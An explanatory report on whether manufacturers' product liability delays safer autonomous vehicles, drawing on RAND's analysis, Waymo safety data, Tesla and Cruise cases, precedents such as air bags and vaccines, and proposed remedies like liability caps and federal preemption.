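# Manufacturer liability and the delay of life-saving autonomous vehicles

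## RAND's argument: how liability could delay a safer car

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, at least in some conditions, with no human responsible for watching the road. The victim of an ordinary crash usually claims against a driver, whose insurer pays. If an autonomous vehicle crashes, there may be no driver to claim against, so the claim goes to the manufacturer. In this report, the manufacturer is the company answerable for the vehicle or its driving system, which may be a carmaker or a software developer that runs its own fleet. Since the 1990s, lawyers and policy researchers have worried that the prospect of such claims could keep companies from selling vehicles that would save lives on balance.

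RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology: A Guide for Policymakers* (2014), by James Anderson, Nidhi Kalra, Karlyn Stanley, Paul Sorensen, Constantine Samaras and Oluwatobi Oluwatola. They expected manufacturers' liability to rise and thought this "may lead to inefficient delays" in adoption. In economics, an inefficient delay is one that does society more harm than good.

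Much of RAND's reasoning had appeared five years earlier in Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009), *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, a report for a California research programme that predicted the same inefficient delays. Marchant and Lindor (2012) were more pessimistic in *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, writing that the technology was "potentially doomed" if manufacturers lost enough lawsuits over small design choices. RAND published its guide again in 2016, and Anderson, Kalra and colleagues (2016), *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, again covered liability for drivers, insurers and manufacturers. The quotations below are from the 2014 text, which RAND had already corrected once for errors about state laws that did not affect its findings.

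### The law in brief

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The usual ground for suing a driver is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Kalra and colleagues cite Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If bad brakes create a 50 percent chance of a $10,000 injury, a driver who refuses a repair costing less than $5,000 is negligent. Nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and insurers settle most crashes by simpler rules of thumb, such as presuming that a driver who hit another car from behind was at fault.

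A claim against a manufacturer falls under product liability, the law on harm from defective products, which recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a severed cable. Liability for it is strict, meaning the maker pays no matter how careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to warn of a hidden danger.

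Marchant and Lindor expect design defects to matter most for autonomous vehicles, and courts have two main tests for such defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. RAND thought this test could be costly for manufacturers, because buyers may have unrealistic ideas of what the car can do. Under the cost-benefit test, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and the result often depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm.

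### The argument, step by step

1. Responsibility moves from the driver to the manufacturer. Marchant and Lindor cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the primary cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of only 130. Without a human driver, most of the crashes that still happen will look like failures of the vehicle.
2. The manufacturer pays for those remaining crashes but earns nothing for most of the crashes it prevents. A buyer will pay something for their own safety. A pedestrian whom the car does not hit pays nobody. Economists call such a benefit to outsiders a positive externality.
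3. Facing a bill without a matching reward, the manufacturer withholds the technology or raises its price.
4. Adoption slows.
5. People die who would have lived.

RAND spread these steps over two chapters and treated the benefit that outsiders receive without paying mainly as a reason to consider subsidies. The evidence for the third step was thin in 2014. It consisted largely of what people in the industry said in 30 interviews (one association executive reported that carmakers "will not shut up about liability") and the precedent of air bags, which carmakers had resisted partly because they feared that responsibility for crashes would shift to them.

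The last step is easy to underestimate because new safety features spread slowly. RAND cites an estimate that a feature takes about 30 years after its introduction to reach 95 percent of registered cars. If a technology would prevent a tenth of the 32,000 American road deaths of 2011 once every car had it, introducing it a year late would eventually lead to about 3,200 more deaths, assuming it then spread at the same pace. Those deaths would be spread over decades, and nobody could identify which ones the delay had caused.

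RAND gives the example of an automatic braking system that prevents 80 percent of the crashes it is meant to prevent. In the other 20 percent, the system fails and the crash happens as it would have in an ordinary car, so the system has made nobody worse off. But the victims of those crashes can sue the manufacturer, arguing that the brakes did not work, and RAND thought a company might leave the system out "purely on the basis of expected liability costs".

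In this example, RAND labels the victims' claim a manufacturing defect, which does not fit well with its own definition. A system designed to prevent four out of five crashes has not departed from its design if it does so. The more natural claim is that the design should have been better, and that gives the manufacturer more room to defend itself. Automatic braking is also driver assistance, technology that steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for supervising it. A careless driver would share the blame, so the manufacturer would rarely pay for all of the remaining 20 percent.

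### A worked example

An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose a group of conventional cars has 1,000 crashes a year at $50,000 each. The owners pay the full $50 million through their insurance premiums. They then switch to autonomous vehicles, which cut crashes by 80 percent, and the manufacturer becomes liable for the remaining 200 crashes, which cost $10 million. If it recovers the full amount through a higher price, which economists call pass-through, the owners pay $10 million more for their cars and $50 million less for insurance. They are $40 million better off, so liability gives them no reason to keep their old cars.

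Now suppose each crash costs the manufacturer six times as much as it used to cost the owners, because damages are higher and lawsuits are expensive. The manufacturer would pay $60 million for 200 crashes at $300,000 each. If it passed the full cost on to the owners, they would be $10 million worse off than before, even though there would be 80 percent fewer crashes.

The general rule takes three quantities. Let r be the fraction by which automation reduces crash costs, m the manufacturer's cost for each dollar of remaining crash cost, and s the share of the old crash costs that owners bore. For every dollar of old crash cost, owners stop paying s and start paying m(1−r). Liability therefore outweighs their saving when

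m(1−r) > s.

Dividing by (1−r) gives the break-even multiplier, s/(1−r). Above it, owners lose by switching.

| Reduction in crash costs (r) | Break-even m if owners bore all the old costs (s = 1) | Break-even m if owners bore half (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 10 |

A very safe vehicle can remain viable even when the legal system is expensive, because it leaves so few crashes to litigate. But if a vehicle is only slightly safer than a human driver, its manufacturer takes over nearly all the old crash costs, and a small mark-up on them wipes out the owners' gain. This is a problem for RAND's guiding principle that policymakers should permit and encourage the technology as soon as it is better than the average human driver, because r is then barely above zero and the pressure from liability is greatest.

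The rule leaves out the price of the sensors and the hours that an owner can spend reading or working instead of driving, which may matter more to buyers than any insurance bill. It counts only what owners pay, although they are also the people most likely to be in the car, so they avoid injury when a crash is prevented and collect damages when one happens. It assumes that the manufacturer pays for every remaining crash. The term m also combines legal fees, which are a real cost to society, with higher damages, which may simply mean that victims are finally compensated in full. In the invented example, owners lose $10 million by switching, but the switch prevents 800 crashes, which a policymaker would also want to count.

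### Can manufacturers pass the cost on?

RAND acknowledged, against its own argument, that even if carmakers end up paying for more crashes, they may be able to recover the money from customers who no longer need to spend so much on insurance. Americans spent roughly $157 billion on car insurance in 2009. On this view, buyers would pay the premium as part of the price of the car. One of RAND's interviewees, a developer of autonomous vehicles, called this transfer an "insurable risk".

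In *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017), Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, predicts that manufacturers will bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie" of total crash costs. He leaves open whether they will pay more or less in dollars than they do now.

Smith assumes that every vehicle in the United States drives itself. Without any gain in safety, crashes would cost society $975 billion a year, including lost life and lost quality of life as well as medical bills and repairs. He assumes that manufacturers pay 54 percent of the crash costs that remain after any gain in safety. Private insurers cover that share of the purely economic costs today, and Smith calls its use here essentially arbitrary. He divides the manufacturers' total by 260 million vehicles and subtracts the $520 that an average owner was paying for liability insurance.

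| Reduction in crash costs | Liability cost per vehicle per year | After subtracting the old premium |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 20% | $1,600 | $1,100 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 80% | $400 | a saving of $100 |

Smith describes costs of this size as large but not extraordinarily so, and concludes that existing product liability law is probably compatible with the technology. His figures imply that owners break even when automation cuts crash costs by about 74 percent. If victims recovered only their economic losses, the costs he estimates would fall to a third, and the break-even point would drop to about 22 percent. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on how fully courts make manufacturers pay for pain and lost life, which nobody knew in 2017.

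In the rule's terms, Smith's m is only 0.54 because his manufacturers pay about half of what crashes cost. Switching is expensive in his first three scenarios because s is so small. Liability premiums of $520 a vehicle cover about 14 percent of the $975 billion.

Smith had another reason to distrust forecasts that liability would deter companies. A 1993 report for the Federal Highway Administration predicted that liability would probably keep companies away from advanced vehicle control systems unless the federal government limited it. Carmakers later sold driver assistance widely without special exemptions from product liability law.

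### What could defeat pass-through

The value of s is small because most states require drivers to carry only $25,000 of insurance for a death, while Smith puts the average cost of a death to society at about $9 million. The median American household had a net worth of $69,000 in 2011, so there is often little to collect beyond the policy, and lawyers do not bring claims that nobody can pay. A manufacturer can pay, so when it replaces the driver as defendant, the car's price includes costs that victims and their families used to absorb. The autonomous vehicle then looks more expensive than the conventional one even if it is much safer, because conventional drivers never paid the full cost of their crashes. This may be the strongest objection to pass-through, since it doesn't assume that juries are irrational, but it is as much an objection to the rules for human drivers as to product liability.

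Buyers may make the problem worse because, as Marchant and Lindor point out, people undervalue products that reduce future risks and so will not pay a price that fairly reflects the added safety. A buyer may not weigh lower insurance premiums later against a higher sticker price today.

Hindsight could raise m. A court applying the cost-benefit test is supposed to consider what the manufacturer knew when it made the vehicle. But Marchant and Lindor argue that the plaintiff's expert will know exactly how the crash happened and can nearly always name a small change that would have prevented it. The court then weighs a few lines of code against a death and leaves out the thousands of crashes that the system prevented elsewhere. RAND saw the same danger, but also worried that counting all those benefits would excuse a manufacturer who could cheaply have done better.

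Smith adds a case in which the manufacturer pays for someone else's mistake. A careless driver runs a stop sign and hits an autonomous vehicle. Nobody would blame a human driver who was hit this way. But if the careless driver has little insurance, the injured passengers may argue that an automated system should have detected that the other car wasn't slowing down and moved out of the way. A jury might agree, and in some circumstances the manufacturer could owe all the damages.

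Smith's data on past verdicts give some idea of how large m might be for fatal crashes. Defendants won 64 percent of the product liability verdicts and 38 percent of the ordinary negligence verdicts, but the median award to a winning plaintiff was $5 million in product cases and $2 million in negligence cases. Multiplying the plaintiff's chance of winning by the median award makes a product claim worth about one and a half times as much as a negligence claim. This estimate is crude and omits legal fees and the many cases that settle, but it is far below the sixfold multiplier in the invented example.

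Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, are harder to price. Marchant and Lindor cite research on "betrayal aversion", the strong emotional reaction people have when a safety device causes harm, and fear that juries will act on it. Smith collected conflicting figures on how often punitive damages are awarded. In one analysis they accompanied between 4 and 27 percent of awards, compared with 1 percent in motor negligence cases. A study of state courts in 2005 found them in 1 percent of the product liability cases that plaintiffs won.

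Such gaps in knowledge are themselves a problem. Smith separates exposure, the amount a company will have to pay, from uncertainty about that amount. A company can build even a high cost into its price if the cost is predictable. If it isn't, the company and its insurers may wait or charge enough to cover a bad outcome that never comes. RAND noted that one programming error might affect many cars at once, and insurers find rare large losses harder to price than frequent small ones. RAND also described a "catch-22" in which courts can settle how much liability there is only after someone has sold the technology and someone else has sued over it. This uncertainty should shrink with experience, so it explains a delay better than a permanent absence. Smith suggests that companies can also manage it by selling rides instead of cars, since they can change a price per mile as they learn what crashes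 cost them.

### RAND's own doubts

RAND set out this argument but did not recommend acting on it. Its guide noted that manufacturers could pass their costs on and insure against them, and concluded that it was "not clear that liability concerns justify any intervention at this point". It reviewed several ways of limiting liability, found serious drawbacks in them and warned that such interventions "may do more harm than good". The guide's 2009 forerunner, by Kalra and colleagues, was less cautious. It suggested that Congress consider displacing state lawsuits if it created a comprehensive set of federal rules for the technology.

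RAND also said that a delay "may be perfectly appropriate" for extremely complex technologies such as fully autonomous vehicles, because proving them reliable in all the conditions they will meet is enormously difficult. It considered delays problematic for technologies that "provide benefits some of the time and do no additional harm otherwise". Automatic braking fits that description, but a driverless car does not, because it can cause crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

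## Whether liability has slowed autonomous vehicles in practice

When RAND published its guide in 2014, no company carried paying passengers in driverless cars. Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and still belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. By September 2026, it had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 357,000 a week, though nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger.

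Waymo's cars drive a little over 4 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for less than a hundredth of one percent of the total. That is still enough to test parts of RAND's argument that could only be guesses when RAND published it.

### Are the vehicles safer?

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had about 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,024 that average human drivers would have had. They had about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

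The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways, and Waymo weights them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate, because federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The reduction also varies by type of crash, from 96 percent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections to only 48 percent for rear-end injury crashes.

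Waymo's staff chose these methods, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, studied about 50 million Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show an 84 percent reduction in injury crashes there. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal regulator. It compares the mix of crash types, not crash rates, so it cannot show whether the other companies' cars are also safer.

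The most useful evidence for a dispute about liability is an insurance-claims study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, because claims are closer than crashes to what a manufacturer has to pay for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. The injury result rests on only two claims, where the researchers expected about 26. Waymo employees co-wrote the study.

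It is still unclear how many deaths the cars prevent. At the national average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The evidence is also limited because the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Still, Waymo appears to meet the condition that the vehicles be safer on balance in the cities it has chosen. Liability would most discourage cars that are only barely safer, and Waymo's are much safer than that. With an 82 percent reduction, the break-even multiplier in the rule m(1−r) > s is about 5.6 if owners used to bear all crash costs and 2.8 if they bore half.

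### The verdict against Tesla and the cases around it

The largest award so far involved a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

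In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Tesla's share of the compensatory damages at $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had earlier offered to settle for $60 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

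The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla replied that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, supports Tesla in the appeal with RAND's argument. It contends that Tesla might have reduced its exposure by leaving out driver assistance, and that other companies will abandon life-saving features if the verdict stands, but it names no company that has done so.

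The brief makes a serious point about hindsight. None of the three missing features was standard in 2019, and McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But the jury also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over crash data it had told the plaintiffs did not exist. This verdict is therefore a poor guide to what a more careful manufacturer should expect.

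The punitive award may also shrink. The Chamber argues that Florida law limits it to $127.7 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. In a case over another fatal crash from 2019, a Florida appeals court refused to allow any punitive damages against Tesla (Capriel, 2025, *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), by Gary Marchant and Rida Bazzi, predicted that juries would be harder on the manufacturer of an autonomous vehicle than on a human driver who caused a similar crash, and warned particularly of punitive damages. The size of the Miami verdict fits that concern, but the allocation of blame fits it less well, because the jury assigned twice as much fault to the human as to the manufacturer. Two juries had already sided with Tesla in 2023, one of them in the first American trial over a death allegedly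 caused by Autopilot, according to Reuters' *Tesla wins first US Autopilot trial involving fatal crash* (2023). All of these cases involved driver assistance, so Tesla could argue that a person was supposed to be watching the road. They provide little evidence of how a jury would treat a car with nobody at the wheel.

Since the Miami verdict, Tesla has avoided juries in several cases through settlements. One was with the family of Johna Story, a 71-year-old whom a Tesla struck on an Arizona highway in 2023 while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to the company's automation. Tesla also settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California at about 70 miles per hour. A judge had allowed claims to proceed that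 the name "Autopilot" was misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). In June 2026 a Texas family sued Tesla and a driver whose car had crashed through the wall of their house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that an automated system was engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this when *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) was published.

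The Miami judgment equals about 3 percent of the $7.1 billion profit Tesla reported for 2024, or about $76 a car if spread over the 3.2 million vehicles in a current federal investigation of Tesla's software. Tesla could easily pass the cost of one such verdict on to buyers, but not the cost of dozens a year. Because the settlements are confidential, outsiders can't tell how much Tesla pays in total.

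### Claims against driverless services

The record for driverless cars is thinner and consists mostly of settlements. The first pedestrian death came in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car was not fully driverless because it had a safety driver behind the wheel, who was not watching the road. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

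In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. The human driver had fled, which made Cruise the obvious party to pay. Smith had predicted much the same for crashes set off by careless and poorly insured drivers, although in this case the Cruise car itself caused the dragging.

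Waymo faces suits too. Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo and Alphabet after a passenger opened a car door into her path. According to Futurism, she alleges that the car had stopped illegally in a bike lane and that its system for warning passengers failed. DK Law, a firm that represents injured people, says victims in California can sue Waymo for both negligence and product liability. It also says that the state requires the company to carry $5 million of liability insurance and that no settlement amounts are public.

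### What changed companies' decisions

If fear of liability were delaying autonomous vehicles, it should affect companies' decisions. Their official filings are weak evidence that it does. Tesla's annual reports warn that product liability claims could harm the business and disclose that Tesla largely self-insures against them, but companies list even remote risks in such reports, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

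Cruise is the best test, because it closed after a serious crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe for public operation and accusing the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016. A $12 million settlement would be about a tenth of one percent of that. Executives may also have worried about liability without saying so, but the loss of the permits and the continuing expense are enough to explain the decision.

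Driving safely without human help was very hard, and it would have been under any liability law. In 2022 Ford gave up on Argo AI, the self-driving company it owned jointly with Volkswagen, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's executives said profitable full autonomy at scale was still a long way off. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 after years of heavy losses. Even Waymo, the most successful company in the field, which began as a Google project in 2009, didn't open a fully driverless service to the public until 2020, in Phoenix.

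The need for government permission has also constrained companies. They need permits in California, and New York has not allowed commercial driverless taxis. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to permit them outside New York City because the legislature did not support it. Federal regulators can also intervene after a crash. In January 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation of about 3,067 Waymo vehicles after one struck a child near a school (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Waymo opened service in more cities while under investigation.

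Some manufacturers have volunteered to accept the liability that RAND expected them to fear. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive announced that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The promise cost Volvo nothing at the time because it had no such car for sale. Mercedes-Benz went further, taking responsibility for the performance of its Drive Pilot system while it was engaged. The system, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and later in parts of the United States, let drivers look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. In January 2026, the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive.

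Tesla instead kept the human driver responsible, a course RAND had also anticipated. It sells private owners a system called Full Self-Driving but requires them to supervise it. This may be the clearest example of liability shaping the industry. The arrangement gives a manufacturer a reason to sell a car that does nearly all the driving, but to stop just short of the point where it would have to answer for every crash. The Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that juries may no longer accept this "blame the driver" strategy. If so, lawsuits could make supervised systems less attractive and push manufacturers towards cars that can drive themselves. But other explanations for Tesla's choice are at least as plausible, above all that its software still needed supervision.

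The verdict has not made Tesla visibly more cautious. The company has kept seeking approval for its software around the world, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has staked more of its future on robotaxis, which would have no private driver to blame.

In 2026, some supporters of autonomous vehicles accused trial lawyers of obstructing deployment by lobbying against laws that would permit it. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, had already fought over a federal autonomous vehicle bill in 2018 because it wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration, and the bill died in the Senate. If lobbying keeps a state closed, however, the cars are absent because of a legislature's decision rather than a manufacturer's fear of being sued, so limiting damages would not necessarily open the state. Manufacturers lobby as well. A firm that represents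 Tesla in Florida recently registered to lobby on liability for driver assistance, according to Electrek.

### Air bags and medical implants

RAND relied on air bags as a precedent. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s and then stopped, and carmakers fought federal requirements for much of the next decade. They feared lawsuits, but they also objected to the cost and doubted that customers would pay. The fear of lawsuits had some basis, because early air bags inflated so forcefully that they killed about 290 people between 1990 and 2008, many of them children or small adults. Federal researchers estimate that frontal air bags had also saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

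Plaintiffs also sued carmakers for leaving air bags out, so liability gave carmakers reasons both to resist air bags and to install them. Carmakers stopped resisting without getting any general immunity from lawsuits. A federal rule issued in 1984 required automatic protection, which could be either air bags or automatic seat belts. Chrysler made driver's air bags standard in its American-built cars by 1990, before Congress required them. The case shows that manufacturers can delay a life-saving device for years, but not how much of the delay came from liability.

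*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), a study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, provides better evidence. It uses a sudden change in legal risk around 1990. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars a year on its defence. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers, and large ones stopped selling materials to companies that made permanent implants.

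Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, a difference-in-differences design that removes trends affecting both groups. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' patenting in polymers did not fall significantly, since implants were a very small part of their business.

This is good evidence that liability can suppress useful innovation. But the companies that held back first were suppliers that earned almost nothing from implants and could avoid the risk by refusing to sell. Waymo is in the opposite position because driverless cars are its whole business. A closer parallel would be a company that sells a cheap sensor or chip to many industries and decides that selling to carmakers isn't worth the risk of lawsuits. Patents are also a rough measure of innovation, and fewer patents doesn't necessarily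 mean fewer life-saving products.

### What delay would cost

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many lives would be lost by waiting for autonomous vehicles to become safer. They compared allowing the vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly every case, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

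Those totals depend on autonomous vehicles taking over a large share of American driving, and on the cars improving faster once many are on the road. The model also leaves out the possibility that crashes by mediocre early vehicles would turn the public against the technology. Cruise's experience suggests this is a real danger, since one crash and the company's handling of it ended a service in several cities.

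The current data support part of the model by showing that large reductions in injuries are possible. They do not show that releasing a car early, when it is 10 percent safer, will cause it to become 80 percent safer. Waymo has already passed the model's 75 percent threshold for injury crashes in the cities it reports on, so the choice that Kalra and Groves studied mostly no longer applies to its cars. It still applies to newer competitors with short safety records.

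Waymo's current service allows a more modest estimate. The company calculates that its cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, suspending the service for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes, and the number would grow with the fleet. A court, a regulator or a company's own accountants would be equally answerable for those injuries if they caused the delay.

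## Liability caps, preemption and other proposed remedies

RAND's guide considered six ways for legislatures or courts to relieve the manufacturer if liability did delay a safer car. Each addresses a particular step in the argument that liability causes delay, and leaves someone else to pay for the crashes that still happen.

| Remedy | Where it acts | Who then bears the loss | Incentive to build a safer vehicle |
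|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap or immunity | Shrinks the manufacturer's bill (step 2) | Badly injured victims and their health insurers | Weaker under a cap, largely gone under immunity |
| Federal standards that displace lawsuits | Removes the bill for vehicles that comply (step 2) | Victims of vehicles that met the standard | Strong up to the standard, weak beyond it |
| Federal reinsurance | Makes the worst losses insurable, so there is less reason to hold back (step 3) | Taxpayers, for the largest losses | Mostly intact, except for rare disasters |
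| No-fault compensation | Keeps the cost with car owners (step 1) | Owners, through their premiums | Weak unless insurers charge less for safer models |
| Fixed presumption that a human is driving | Stops responsibility from moving (step 1) | The presumed driver and that person's insurer | Weak |
| Cost-benefit test that counts all prevented crashes | Excuses vehicles that are safer overall (step 2) | Victims of those vehicles | Strong until the vehicle beats a human driver, weak after that |

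### Caps, immunity and their precedents

In the invented example of 1,000 crashes that fall to 200, each remaining crash cost the manufacturer $300,000, and owners lost $10 million by switching. A cap that held the cost of each crash to $200,000 would cut the manufacturer's bill from $60 million to $40 million, so owners would gain $10 million by switching. The $20 million reduction would come mainly from the most seriously injured people, because a cap only affects large awards. The manufacturer would also save less by preventing one more crash.

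A liability cap saves the most money for manufacturers whose cars crash most often. If the aim is to reward manufacturers for benefits to pedestrians and other outsiders, a subsidy can do that without reducing victims' compensation. RAND doubted that changing tort law was the best way to subsidise the technology. It also expected that it would be hard to define which vehicles qualify, which would matter a great deal to companies selling advanced driver assistance.

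Industry executives interviewed by RAND pointed to the liability protection given to nuclear power, vaccines and aviation. Later developments in those industries are only partly encouraging.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the federal government covered the rest. Congress later replaced most of the government's coverage with a pool to which every reactor owner must contribute after a serious accident, and the total available now exceeds $16 billion. Utilities ordered many reactors under the Act, but orders nearly stopped in the late 1970s as construction costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. The cap may have been necessary to start the industry, but it was not enough to sustain growth. The pool may be the Act's most useful idea for autonomous vehicles, because it gives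 each owner a financial reason to worry about the others' safety.

Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Injured people must apply to a federal programme before they can sue. The programme pays without proof of fault and is funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The remaining manufacturers kept producing, and the programme has paid out more than $5 billion. But Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 and has never raised the cap, and many contested claims take years. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

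The vaccine tax does not depend on a manufacturer's safety record, so most of the pressure for safety has to come from the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards. A vaccine-style fund for cars would therefore remove the lawsuits without a regulator that approves each product before sale.

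The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 is narrower. It stops most suits against makers of small aircraft once a plane is 18 years old, even if the maker was negligent. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986, resumed production after the Act passed. Shipments recovered to about 2,800 in 2000, still far below their peak. The decline probably had several causes, including liability and a large stock of used planes.

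In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) compared aircraft before and after they passed the 18-year limit and found that the probability of an accident fell once the manufacturer was no longer liable. They argue that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer count on a claim against the manufacturer, and they found changes in flying habits and safety precautions that fit this explanation.

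This finding is the best evidence that less liability can mean fewer accidents, but it depends on a person who can prevent the accident. A pilot can cancel a flight in bad weather, while a passenger in a driverless taxi can do almost nothing about how it drives. The finding applies better to driver assistance, or to owners who neglect to clean a sensor. It also concerns planes designed long before their makers gained immunity, so it cannot show how immunity would affect the design of new planes. The Act preserves the right to sue for people who were not aboard the aircraft, whereas a general cap for autonomous vehicles would also limit pedestrians' claims.

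Federal reinsurance would not change victims' rights. RAND's model for it was the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the largest losses so that private insurers will keep offering cover. This would address the worry that one programming error could affect thousands of cars at once. But it would also give manufacturers less reason to guard against such errors, which are the most serious kind they face.

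### When federal standards displace lawsuits

Preemption can achieve much the same result as immunity. Congress could direct the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to set performance standards, and could bar state lawsuits against manufacturers over vehicles that meet them. Supporters argue that an expert agency can weigh a design's risks better than a jury, and that manufacturers should not face 51 sets of requirements. Opponents object that preemption takes away a victim's means of proving a wrong without replacing it.

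Much depends on the quality of the standard, because a manufacturer can comply with an outdated one and still sell a car that its own engineers know how to improve. A government official told RAND that regulating such fast-moving technology was like "the elephant sitting on the mouse running a race". RAND also raised the possibility of requiring manufacturers to install the most promising technology while exempting them from suits over it. This would directly address the decision to withhold the technology, since leaving it out would be illegal.

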